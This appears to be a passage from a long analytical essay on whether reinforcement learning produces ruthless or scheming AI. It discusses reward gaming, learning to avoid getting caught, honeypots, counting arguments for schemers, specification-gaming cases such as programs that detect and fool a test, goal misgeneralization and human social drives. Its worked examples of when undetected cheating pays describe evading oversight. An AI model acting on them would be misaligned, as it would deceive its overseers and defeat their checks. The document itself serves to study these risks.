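Engineers who can't write down what they want often use a second network, called a reward model, to supply the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) warns that optimizing a learned reward can be dangerous, because the reward may overlook side effects or encourage power-seeking. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If the robot's owner gives high ratings whenever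 she sees it holding a mop, the reward model may learn that holding a mop is good in itself. The robot could then earn reward by carrying a mop around without cleaning anything.

Maximizing a learned reward makes its errors worse, for the same reason that a wide search turns up plans that only look honest. Suppose every plan the robot considers is really worth 5, and the reward model's score for each plan has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring plan will score about 6.5 on average out of 10 plans, about 8.2 out of 1,000, and about 9.9 out of a million, but it will still be worth only 5.

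The optimist in *Self-dialogue* objects that a planning agent doesn't search for errors in the reward model, since it plans to satisfy its critic. The pessimist replies with a story about an AI that likes watching videos of happy people. While editing a video, it accidentally produces a strange texture that the reward model scores absurdly high. The critic updates, the AI now wants that texture, and its next edit goes a little further in the same direction. The AI thus moves toward the reward model's errors without looking for them. This answer is convincing as long as training continues and the AI is free to experiment.

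Engineers can penalize plans that differ too much from the reward model's training examples. Byrnes thinks a penalty strong enough to work would also stop an agent from having new ideas. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested a subtler method, in which the reward model also estimates its own uncertainty and subtracts, say, five standard deviations from each score. A familiar plan with a score of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would count as 5, while a strange plan with a score of 9 and a standard deviation of 1 would count as 4. The agent could still investigate the strange plan cautiously, and the penalty would shrink if the plan turned out well.

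The commenter called this a solved problem in statistics, but that is too optimistic for this use, because the method depends on the reward model's uncertainty estimates being accurate. If the model mistakenly gave the strange plan a standard deviation of 0.2, the plan would count as 8 and win easily.

### "Do not do it" and "do not get caught"

Byrnes believes that behaviorist reward functions, which ignore what an agent is thinking, have a deeper flaw. The reward models used to train chatbots are behaviorist because they take in text and output a number. He argues that such a reward reinforces "follow rules" only inconsistently, but consistently reinforces following them unless the agent can get away with breaking them. He expects the second motive to win, which is how he explains "it's bad to lie" becoming "it's bad to get caught lying".

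A small critic shows how this could happen. It predicts reward as a × F + b × L, where F is 1 if the robot followed a rule and L is 1 if it appeared to, and each is 0 otherwise. At first a is 1 and b is 0, so the robot values only following the rule. Then it breaks the rule by accident, nobody notices, and it gets a reward of 1 when the critic had predicted 0. Suppose each update changes the weight on every feature that equals 1 by a tenth of the error. Then b rises to 0.1. The next time the robot follows the rule in plain view, the critic predicts 1.1 but the reward is 1, so both weights drop by 0.01, to 0.99 and 0.09. If both kinds of event keep happening, the weights approach a = 0 and b = 1, the only pair that predicts every reward correctly, and the robot ends up valuing only the appearance of following the rule.

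This can start even when the agent follows the rule. If it appears to have broken the rule and gets no reward, the critic's prediction is too high and *a* falls to 0.9.

If the trainers were never fooled, the critic would make no errors and *a* would stay at 1, so the speed of the change depends on how often they are fooled. With many honest jobs in between, about 14 undetected violations move half of the value from following the rule to appearing to follow it. If the robot gets away with a violation once in 1,000 attempts, this shift takes about 14,000 attempts. Byrnes is right about the direction of the pressure in this example, but a developer with careful trainers might finish training before it had much effect. The example assumes that the critic can distinguish real compliance from apparent compliance, and that the robot wants what the critic scores highly.

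The optimist in *Self-dialogue* hopes that an agent will protect its own values by refusing to experiment with cheating, as a person can avoid getting addicted to cigarettes by never trying one. The pessimist answers that the agent has to break some rules to learn what they are, and that it will come to cheat gradually. If it earns a reward for saying something it believes, it will earn the same reward for saying something it only 95 percent believes, and then something it only 90 percent believes. This is plausible for white lies and flattery, but less so for escaping from a laboratory, which an agent could hardly attempt without noticing.

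Trainers can also set honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish an agent that takes one. Byrnes doubts that this would make the agent dislike misbehaving. He imagines a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the door open, this prisoner won't sit and wait for the police. Byrnes also compares taking a honeypot to buying a bad scone, which teaches the buyer to choose more carefully but doesn't stop them from liking good scones.

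The prison example shows that punishment may not remove a desire that is already strong, but not that training creates such a desire, because the prisoner wanted freedom before he went to prison. The optimist proposes using honeypots early, while the agent is too weak to recognize them and has no settled wish to escape. The pessimist replies that trainers might catch every escape attempt but would still miss many small deceptions, and that the agent would develop a broader desire to cheat undetected from those.

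Byrnes defends this last step by comparing the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and then wants to go to outer space. Nobody can easily stop a child from ever enjoying heights. But many children who sneak a cookie don't grow up wanting to rob banks, because they also care about other things. So how far small deceptions generalize must depend partly on what else the agent values.

Another commenter noted that training rewards actions over a limited period, so sneaky power-seeking should appeal to an agent only if it leads to reward within that period. Byrnes answered that a planning agent can plan much further ahead than the period it was trained over, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. This example shows that long-term goals can arise without long-term rewards, but not how often training would produce them in an AI.

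### When cheating pays

Even if training favors undetected cheating, the agent has to be able to tell in advance when cheating will go undetected. Suppose the household robot can skip cleaning under the sofa. Compared with doing the job properly, the robot gains 0.2 by skipping if nobody notices and loses 1 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is q, skipping has an average value of 0.2(1 − q) − q = 0.2 − 1.2q, which is positive only if q is below 1/6.

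A robot that always skips the sofa loses 0.16 per skip on average if the owner catches 30 percent of the skips. But that 30 percent may be an average of 5 percent when she is away and 55 percent when she is home, if she is away half the time. A robot that skips the sofa only when she is away gains 0.14 per skip on average.

To gain from this, the robot must be able to tell when she is away. Each time it skips the sofa while she is home, it loses 0.46. Suppose it judges correctly with probability x, whether she is home or away, and skips the sofa whenever it thinks she is away. It gains on average only if 0.14x is more than 0.46(1 − x), so x must be above about 77 percent. Below that, it does better by always cleaning the sofa.

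One of Byrnes's critics similarly argued that AI assistants supervising an AI in training don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit them. The critic called this "a much lower bar", though still a high one. Byrnes granted that assistants could prevent an agent from sliding far toward open manipulation. But he insisted that they would still miss some violations, and that the agent would want to escape if it were sure of success, whether or not it ever got the chance.

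The calculation supports the critic if the agent thinks detection is equally likely everywhere, which random inspections by hidden cameras might achieve. It supports Byrnes if the agent can find even a few situations that are reliably safe from detection, and a more capable agent will presumably be better at finding them. Harsher punishment doesn't change this. If the penalty for getting caught is 4, skipping the sofa loses 0.01 on average at a 5 percent chance of detection, but still gains about 0.16 at a 1 percent chance.

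### Is honesty cheaper?

A calculating robot has to consider whether anyone is watching before it decides whether to clean under the sofa, while an honest robot just cleans there. If that extra effort reduces reward by more than cheating adds, training should favor the honest robot. Suppose one decision in 100 offers a chance to cheat, and half of those chances have a 5 percent risk of detection. Perfect judgment about which chances to take would then add 0.0007 to the reward per decision. If checking for an audience reduced the reward by 0.001 per decision, the honest robot would score better.

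A defender of Byrnes can give the strategy-stealing reply, named after game theory arguments in which one player copies another's strategy. A ruthless robot can do whatever an honest robot does, so it will behave honestly when that earns more reward and can cheat the rest of the time. It also doesn't need to consider cheating at every decision. If it checked whether anyone was watching only when it heard the front door close, say once in 20 decisions, the reward lost to checking would fall to an average of 0.00005 per decision. If all the safe chances to cheat came at those moments, the ruthless robot would again earn more than the honest one.

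This reply refutes the claim that training must favor honesty because honesty performs better. But it shows only that a ruthless robot could do about as well as an honest one, and perhaps slightly better. It doesn't show that training would produce a ruthless robot, since a ruthless robot that always copied honest behavior would earn no more reward than an honest one.

Copying would fail if trainers could reward the robot's reasons as well as its actions. One commenter doubted that this would fully solve the problem, because a reward based on an imperfect reading of an agent's thoughts can teach it to fake the thoughts that earn reward. Byrnes partly agreed, and said his argument applies to at least some rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent.

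Honesty may also be simpler to learn than honesty with exceptions. Byrnes answers that MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, so a far more capable agent could surely learn that breaking rules is fine unless it might get caught. He thinks simplicity could break a tie, but not outweigh direct experience of successful cheating. This is fair if the agent has often cheated successfully in training. If it rarely has, simplicity and cost could still determine what it learns.

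### Counting schemers

In 2023 Joe Carlsmith, who also made the six-step argument for catastrophe, examined whether training would produce schemers, which are agents that behave well in training to gain power later. One argument that it would is based on counting goals. An honest agent needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly any such goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. More goals are therefore compatible with scheming, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

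Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a network learns to answer yes or no to every pattern of ten switches, each on or off. There are 1,024 patterns, and training covers 100 of them. There are 2⁹²⁴ ways to answer the other 924, or about 10²⁷⁸, and only one follows the intended rule in every case. If every way were equally likely, the network would have practically no chance of success, yet real networks often generalize well.

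Their objection is decisive against anyone who treats all the possibilities as equally likely. One can try to repair the argument by counting settings of the network's weights instead. If far more settings produce simple rules than complicated ones, that helps explain why networks generalize. But then we need to know whether more settings produce schemers or honest agents, and we can't infer that from the number of goals a schemer could have.

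Carlsmith relied more on a looser version. In his view, there seem to be many ways for an agent to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. The example of the switches is a weaker objection to this version, because this version doesn't claim that all goals are equally likely. But it is also much weaker evidence, since it gives a reason to investigate scheming but not much reason to expect it.

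The success of neural networks at generalizing also doesn't show that they will generalize honestly. Trainers can check whether a network has learned the rule for the switches by testing it on new patterns. Testing may not reveal whether an agent is honest, because a scheming agent that is willing to wait may give the same answers as an honest one on every test that trainers can run safely.

### What could replace the count

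A better argument requires showing which goals training makes more likely, and why. One factor is how simple a goal is for a network to represent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. A schemer has to work out each time that behaving well now will help it later, while an agent that wants reward, or wants to help, can start the task without that step. Speed therefore counts against schemers, particularly if training penalizes long deliberation, but it doesn't favor kindness over a direct desire for reward.

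Simplicity is also hard to measure. "Help her" is a short phrase in English, but its length is a poor guide to how many weights a network needs to represent the idea. That number probably depends on what the network has already learned. A network with a rich concept of helping people might need only a small change to start valuing it.

What the agent tries early in training also affects what it learns, because of the factor p(1 − p). A robot that starts out mopping 999 times in 1,000 rarely uses the rug, so using the rug is rarely rewarded. Language models start reinforcement learning with habits from human text, so this gives more reason for optimism about them than about an agent that starts untrained. But if training continues for long enough, the agent may still try a rare behavior that earns high reward, and training may then strengthen it.

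*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favors reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In this model, sufficiently diverse training can favor reward-seeking even when its starting probability is very low. The diversity required rises as the starting probability falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. For instance, if a tenfold drop in the starting probability required twice as much diversity, a thousandfold drop would require eight times as much. A possible reason, which Turner suggested in 2022, is that thinking about reward could help on every task, while a habit like solving mazes earns reward only on mazes.

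The model improves on counting because it makes predictions that experiments could check. It is still a toy model, and it compares reward-seeking only with narrow habits. Trying to do what people want is also useful on almost every task, so diverse training might strengthen that too. That motive and reward-seeking would earn different rewards only where the trainers misjudged what the agent had done, so which becomes stronger may depend on how often that happens.

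## What game-playing and simulated agents have shown

The older reinforcement learning and planning programs that Byrnes appeals to often reached high scores in ways nobody had intended, and researchers documented many of these cases. Most of the programs played games or controlled simulated bodies, and most of the results are old. These results still matter here because the programs got their abilities from reward or selection, as Byrnes's agent would, and not from imitating people.

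### Programs that found loopholes

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When the arm was rewarded only for a finished stack, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack bricks. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for progress, including one for grasping the first brick, which the program detected from the brick's height. In one version, the program measured that height from the wrong point. According to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, the point was on the brick's bottom face, so the arm learned to raise it by flipping the brick over instead of stacking it. In another version, the arm grasped the brick but didn't stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the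 stacking reward began. The arm eventually learned the whole task with a different combination of rewards.

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a boat-racing game in which the agent got a reward for each green block it hit along the course. The agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again, and never finished the race.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs played tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board, competing to get five in a row. One entry, which Byrnes cites, was a neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. When it did, its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The network was produced by an evolutionary method, which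 makes varied copies of whichever networks score best, rather than by reinforcement learning. It had no critic and did not plan. The example therefore supports only Byrnes's claim that strong selection for a score tends to find loopholes in it, which applies to both methods.

Programs that plan using a learned model of the world have a similar problem. They tend to choose plans that go through the parts of the world the model describes least accurately, according to a 2017 observation in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that Victoria Krakovna maintains.

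Krakovna and her coauthors think algorithms find loopholes and good ideas through the same ability. The Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, which proved pivotal. Its objective was correct, so a surprising way of achieving it was welcome. If an objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. This is good support for Byrnes's claim that capable search exploits its objective, especially since their examples come from several quite different methods.

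### Cheating without a motive

Some of these programs do things that would be dishonest if a person did them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged its attempts through a camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The agent didn't need any concept of a judge or of deception to learn this, because training strengthened whatever movements came before a good rating.

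Lehman and colleagues report that the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds still rose, because the test environment always gave the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognize them and stop copying until the test was over. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterward. Ofria finally succeeded by comparing each program's speed with that of its ancestors while it was running normally.

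People fear this pattern from a scheming AI, but it arose in programs that had no goals. It is evidence that selection can defeat a test without anyone intending it, and a reason to be wary of relying on a fixed test. It is poor evidence about motives, because a schemer and a program with no goals can behave the same way.

The loopholes are hardly evidence of indifference either, because the brick-flipping arm and the tic-tac-toe player had no concept of a person and so could not foresee harming one. They would have found the same loopholes whether or not a more capable agent trained in the same way would care about people. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and someone who thought ruthlessness was 1 percent likely before reading about such cases should still think it is about 1 percent likely afterward, however many they read.

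### Failures without a total

Krakovna and her coauthors had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples* gives a description, the researchers and a source for each case, but not the number of projects in which nothing of the kind happened, so it can't show how often reinforcement learning goes wrong. Sixty failures would be a rate of 10 percent in 600 projects but 0.1 percent in 60,000.

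The list also mixes very different kinds of evidence. Many entries involve evolution, and some aren't from formal studies. One comes from a tweet by a man who connected a neural network to his Roomba and rewarded it for moving fast without hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backward, because the back had no bumpers.

The true rate could also be higher than the list suggests, because a researcher who finds a loophole usually closes it and may never mention it. Lehman and colleagues say the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for, though their 32 anecdotes are also a selective sample.

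Even a complete count would require deciding what to count. Popov and colleagues compared four reward functions for the full stacking task, and only one solved it. That is one success in a count of finished projects, but one success and three failures in a count of reward functions. Some of those failures were only failures to learn. The first count is more useful for predicting what an engineer will have after several attempts. Byrnes worries about agents capable enough to prevent a second attempt, so for him the count of first attempts matters more.

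### A wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

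In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but in a test level with ten keys and five chests, half the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, and sometimes it tried to pick up the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen. It had come to pursue keys as an end rather than as a means of opening chests. It did still open some chests, although Thorstad describes it as ignoring them.

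The experiments also bear on planning agents, which rely on their critics. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun critic gave a high value to the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic valued the spot beside the wall most, so a planner using that critic would have headed there. But the actor kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. One training run with a correct reward had therefore produced two slightly different wrong goals in the same agent.

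When the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) goes further by choosing training levels according to the agent's regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets. Suppose the coin is at the end of 99 levels in 100. An agent that always runs to the end gets about 99 percent of the possible reward, so ordinary training has little to correct. On the remaining level it misses the whole reward, so a method that selects levels with high regret will train it there. The paper proves that an agent can have the wrong goal even if it comes close to maximizing average reward, but not if it comes close to minimizing its worst expected regret. In simple grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary random variation,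 although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

This method makes progress on goal misgeneralization using existing techniques. But regret depends on the reward function. If an honest answer and an undetected lie earn the same reward, the lie causes no regret, so the method does not prioritize such cases for training.

### Text games with labeled harms

None of these agents had anyone to hurt, but in MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023) the player can harm fictional characters. MACHIAVELLI is a set of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the player reads a passage of a story and picks an action from a menu. The actions are labeled for game points and for three kinds of harm: ethical violations, including deception, stealing and killing; disutility, which means making other characters worse off; and power, which covers physical energy, money, social influence and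 effects on others' well-being.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison on ten of the 30 test games, chosen for their wide coverage of harms. They trained a separate agent on each game for 50,000 steps, with points as its only reward. Each agent learned to estimate the value of every action the game offered. It read the text using DeBERTa, a network already trained on human writing, so it didn't learn from scratch.

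Pan and colleagues designed an "artificial conscience" as one way to reduce harm. A second network predicts whether an action is harmful, and if the prediction passes a threshold, the agent subtracts a penalty from that action's value during training. Suppose the agent estimates the value of stealing a horse at 5 and of asking for one at 4. A penalty of 2 lowers the value of stealing to 3, so the agent asks for the horse instead.

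Mujtaba and colleagues proposed a different method that leaves the trained agent unchanged and adjusts its choices afterward. It averages the agent's probability for each action with the probability from a network that predicts harm. If the agent would steal with probability 0.9 and the harm network would allow it with probability 0.1, the agent steals half the time when the two are weighted equally. They applied the method to one kind of harm at a time and averaged the totals.

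| Player | Percent of possible points | Ethical violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Same, with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Agent trained for points, equal mixture with harm network | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |

The harm scores are relative to a random player, which scores 100, so training for points raised violations 62 percent above random play. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) likewise reports that, in the original study, the agents trained without ethical safeguards achieved their goals best and behaved worst.

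The artificial conscience removed about 91 percent of the extra violations and kept about 89 percent of the extra points, so most of the harm was not necessary for a high score. The agent trained for points took harmful actions even though less harmful ones would have scored nearly as well, as we would expect from an agent that gives harm no weight. An agent that gets further in a story may commit more violations just by making more choices, but that can't explain most of the difference, since the agent with the conscience got almost as many points.

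Mixing in the harm network after training gave a worse tradeoff. It reduced violations to the level of random play but kept only about a fifth of the extra points. As Mujtaba and colleagues emphasize, their method reduces harm more and needs no retraining, but an agent trained with a conscience also learned how to succeed without doing much harm.

The result is the best evidence for indifference in this record, because the agent's input described the people it hurt. It still falls short of what Byrnes predicts, since the agent predicted only how many points an action would lead to, not what would happen to a character. Its harm score also depends on how the games award points. If the games had rewarded kindness, an equally indifferent agent would have scored well on ethics.

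The artificial conscience is also an example of what Byrnes asks his critics for, a method available today that makes an agent give up reward to avoid harm, whether or not anyone would catch it. Whether this counts as intrinsic concern is debatable, but in the vase example it would act like a positive c. The conditions here are easy, because the agent picks from a short menu and can't search a million plans for one that the harm network misjudges. The conscience is also easy to override from outside. When Mujtaba and colleagues used their mixing method to encourage harm, agents trained with a conscience came close to the original agent's levels of deception, killing and intended harm.

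### Whether simple agents can tell us about capable ones

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about superintelligence from such experiments, because many of them use very simple systems. He thinks rewards go badly wrong when programmers have to reduce what they want to a crude formula, and that an agent with a good understanding of morality and human instructions might not need one. He also expects goal misgeneralization to become rarer and less extreme as agents grow more capable and see more varied situations, as it does in people. He argues that no known example comes close to the kind of error that would lead an agent to disempower humanity.

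He illustrates this with the keys and chests. He says any current language model could explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. When he suggested the strategy to GPT-4o, it refused, pointing out that the game gives points for opening chests.

Langosco and colleagues' coin result supports Thorstad, since a little variety in training removed much of the error. Thorstad's test of GPT-4o is less convincing because the model already had the rule that chests earn points, while the game agent had to learn its goal from rewards that fitted two goals equally well in training. A fairer comparison would train a model with broad knowledge on the same ambiguous rewards and then test which goal it pursued.

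Greater ability can also make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a learned measure of how good each outcome is. If that measure is biased, a better model of the world lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. Thorstad's expectation is therefore more plausible for errors that varied training can expose than for errors that earn just as much reward as the intended behavior.

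Byrnes would reply that simple agents are harmless only because they are confined. A tic-tac-toe program has no model of the real world, and its programmers can close each loophole after the program finds it. He distinguishes this kind of control from giving an agent good intentions, and expects more capable agents to defeat the control. He also says that researchers have had ruthless programs to experiment on for decades and still don't know how to make them kind.

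The record supports him on how researchers dealt with loopholes. They mostly fixed the score or the simulator and ran the program again, though even that sometimes failed. Lehman and colleagues mention physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got a solution with every atom at the same point in space. The physicists fixed their model, but evolution found another violation of physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

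But these programs were harmless because of their limited abilities as well as their confinement. If someone connected the tic-tac-toe player to the internet, it would still only name squares on a board. Decades of failure to make such programs kind also don't show that kindness is hard to train, because researchers can't train it into a program that can't represent people. A powerful agent could do more than these programs and would understand people better. Byrnes's reply depends on the first difference and Thorstad's objection on the second, and experiments with agents that play tic-tac-toe or collect keys can't show which would matter more.

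## Why humans are mostly not ruthless

People understand each other well, make plans that run for decades and could often gain by hurting someone, yet most of them care about at least some other people. This makes them a much better test of Byrnes's argument than a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Byrnes thinks human brains choose actions through reinforcement learning and planning. If he is right, billions of capable reinforcement learning agents care about others, so this kind of learning doesn't always make a capable agent ruthless.

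Byrnes can't dismiss the human example on the grounds that people aren't capable enough, because in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he credits learning and planning in the brain with language, science, industry and everything else people have invented since the Pleistocene. He also needs another explanation for human kindness than the one he gives for language models, which is imitation, because he says people don't learn by imitation in the same sense. A language model can output the word it predicts, but a person who predicts what a friend will say is predicting sounds, and that prediction doesn't include the commands that would make the person's own mouth produce them.

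### Is the brain a reinforcement learner?

One commenter on Byrnes's dialogue argued that reinforcement learning isn't what makes people special. The commenter thought our main strength is perception, which lets us find useful abstractions in a chaotic world, and that we learn our more advanced ways of planning from our culture. Byrnes answered with the example of a mathematician who tries a proof strategy that fails and is then less likely to try it on a similar problem. He counts this as reinforcement learning and thinks people gain all their expertise through countless changes like it. He agreed that reinforcement learning isn't what makes the human brain special, but said that a brain without it could do almost nothing useful.

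Byrnes and the commenter were partly using "reinforcement learning" differently, since the commenter classed the critic's update rule as conventional programming. If the term covers every process in which success makes an action more likely, Byrnes's premise is hard to deny. But then a brain and an engineered agent may have little else in common, and we can infer less about AI from human kindness. Byrnes thinks the two work in similar ways, so he has to explain why humans usually turn out kind and the engineered agent wouldn't.

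### Rewards for thoughts about people

His explanation is that evolution gave people an unusual reward function. *Social drives 1* describes it as dozens of innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem that, for example, make pain bad and eating when hungry good. People come to want whatever they were thinking about just before a reward, and keep wanting it only if it continues to predict reward.

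Under an ordinary reward function, that condition would gradually remove a dislike of lying. Suppose the household robot that broke the vase starts with c = 0.7, so it values an undetected lie at 0.3 instead of 1. If its reward depends only on the buttons, every undetected lie earns 0.7 more reward than its critic predicted. If each update removes a tenth of the error, c falls to 0.63 after one such lie and to about 0.16 after 14. But if the reward function itself subtracts 0.7 whenever the robot thinks about deceiving its owner, the critic's prediction is correct and c stays at 0.7.

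Byrnes thinks the human brain does something like this, and he gives the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one that a person merely has reason to believe is nearby. If the punishment came only from the detector, people would learn to close their eyes to feel better. He therefore proposes that the reward function contains a predictor of its own, which generalizes from seeing a spider to thinking about one and sends a real punishment in both cases.

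He proposes that another circuit does the same for thoughts about people. Its effect depends on whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like you and what you do |
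| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant even if the friend is far away. Approval Reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that people also get a little Approval Reward from imagining how they look to others, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that we sometimes call this feeling pride. He uses this idea to explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching, which a behaviorist reward function would not teach them to do.

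Approval Reward also helps explain how humans plan. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes considers someone saving for a car. He thinks this person usually feels proud while saving, and isn't just putting up with something unpleasant for a later reward. If so, most human planning includes a check on what others would think of each step. Byrnes expects an AI without Approval Reward to lack that check.

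Sympathy Reward would be dangerous on its own. Byrnes says it gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, and that Approval Reward usually stops them. This closely resembles his example of a planner that drugs a person to make her happy. Sympathy Reward also gives people a reason not to notice suffering. They can look away, decide that the victim is unimportant or doing fine, or start to see the victim as an enemy. So people exploit loopholes in their own reward function, and a better planner with the same function might exploit those loopholes more thoroughly.

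### Evidence from psychopathy and twins

The theory is still speculative. Byrnes says that the cell groups that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science". One commenter asked how Approval Reward could explain why people first began to punish others for breaking harmless norms such as dress codes. The commenter reasoned that this punishment wins approval only if people already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that it could begin with ordinary conflicts and later become a signal, but his reply relied on a mechanism he said he hadn't worked out in detail.

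Psychopathy is better evidence for Byrnes's general point than for the circuit. An estimated 1 to 4 percent of people have it. They can learn, plan and hold a conversation, and they grow up among other people, but they show little guilt or concern. So neither human intelligence nor growing up in a human community guarantees concern for others. Byrnes attributes the type of psychopathy he has in mind to low physiological arousal. In his model, arousal when seeing another person multiplies the sympathy one feels, so people with low arousal get weak sympathy and approval rewards. He thinks some of them still want to dominate others because a different drive produces that desire.

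Other theories can explain psychopathy too. In 2018 Drayton and colleagues showed 106 male prisoners a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls. Most people take longer to say how many dots they can see when the figure sees a different number, because they automatically take its point of view. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores showed less of this delay. This fits Byrnes's theory if people get into the habit of imagining other viewpoints because doing so feels rewarding. But it also fits a theory in which psychopathy begins with a difference in attention, which leads to weak concern for others.

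One commenter on *Social drives 2* reported having almost no empathic concern but a very strong desire to be liked. This shows that a person can have the second with very little of the first, so giving an AI a desire for approval might not make it care about anyone. Byrnes offered several possible explanations, including that the commenter felt guilt but couldn't notice it, and he called them very speculative. A theory that can explain such different cases after the fact needs predictions that could prove it wrong.

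Byrnes also appeals to twin studies, which compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model, the correlation for a trait is A + C between identical twins and A/2 + C between fraternal twins, where A is the share of variation due to genes and C is the share due to the family they grew up in. If the correlations for some personality trait were 0.5 and 0.25, A would be 0.5 and C would be 0. The remaining half of the variation would come from measurement error and from experiences the twins did not share. Byrnes reads this literature as showing that upbringing explains little of the difference between adults from the same culture, so he prefers explanations based on innate drives. He assumes upbringing also explains little of the variation in narrower traits such as empathic concern, but says he hasn't yet studied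 the data.

However, twin studies explain differences between people, and cannot show why nearly everyone has some concern for others. C can be close to zero even if every child needs years of affectionate care to develop that concern, as long as almost every family provides the care. Byrnes accepts that such experience may matter. He calls the human example "not an airtight proof" that someone could build a kind AI, because kindness might require growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

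### Could empathy come for free?

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, thinks empathy needs no special circuit. As Byrnes presents this view in *Against empathy-by-default*, a brain learns to predict its own rewards, and those predictions generalize to similar situations involving other people, so someone who has learned that burning their own hand is bad will also dislike seeing a friend burn hers. If this is true, engineered agents that learn to predict their rewards might develop some empathy too.

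Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. A friend's burn doesn't hurt the person watching, so the learned dislike of seeing it should fade, just as the robot's dislike of lying did. Psychopathy also counts against the theory, since people who have it can learn from reward but show little concern for others. An AI may get even less empathy this way, because its own problems, such as a low battery, have little in common with a person's burned hand.

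### Selection for trustworthy allies

A commenter on Byrnes's dialogue gave a rival explanation that doesn't depend on any particular circuit. Our ancestors needed allies, and they were good at telling who really cared about them. Caring was hard to fake, so evolution favored people who did care. The commenter compared this to joining a cult, where the best way to seem committed is to become a true believer. If people trained AI systems under similar pressure, with equally capable AIs helping to judge them, real concern might develop again, even if the mechanism behind it were quite different.

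Evolution could favor real concern for others even if people usually failed to spot a fake. Suppose a band member who cares about the others is trusted and gets 10 units of help a year, while a member whom the others see as ruthless gets 2. A ruthless member who fools everyone gets 11, because cheating adds 1. If the others see through this member with probability s, the average is 11 − 9s, which is less than 10 when s is above 1/9. But if s fell to 5 percent, the ruthless member would average 10.55 and do better than the one who cared.

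Hare (2017) argues in *Survival of the Friendliest* that selection for friendliness over aggression within groups dominated late human evolution, and compares the result to the domestication of other animals. This makes it plausible that selection can produce a friendly species. But his hypothesis concerns friendliness within the group, so it gives less reason to expect kindness toward outsiders.

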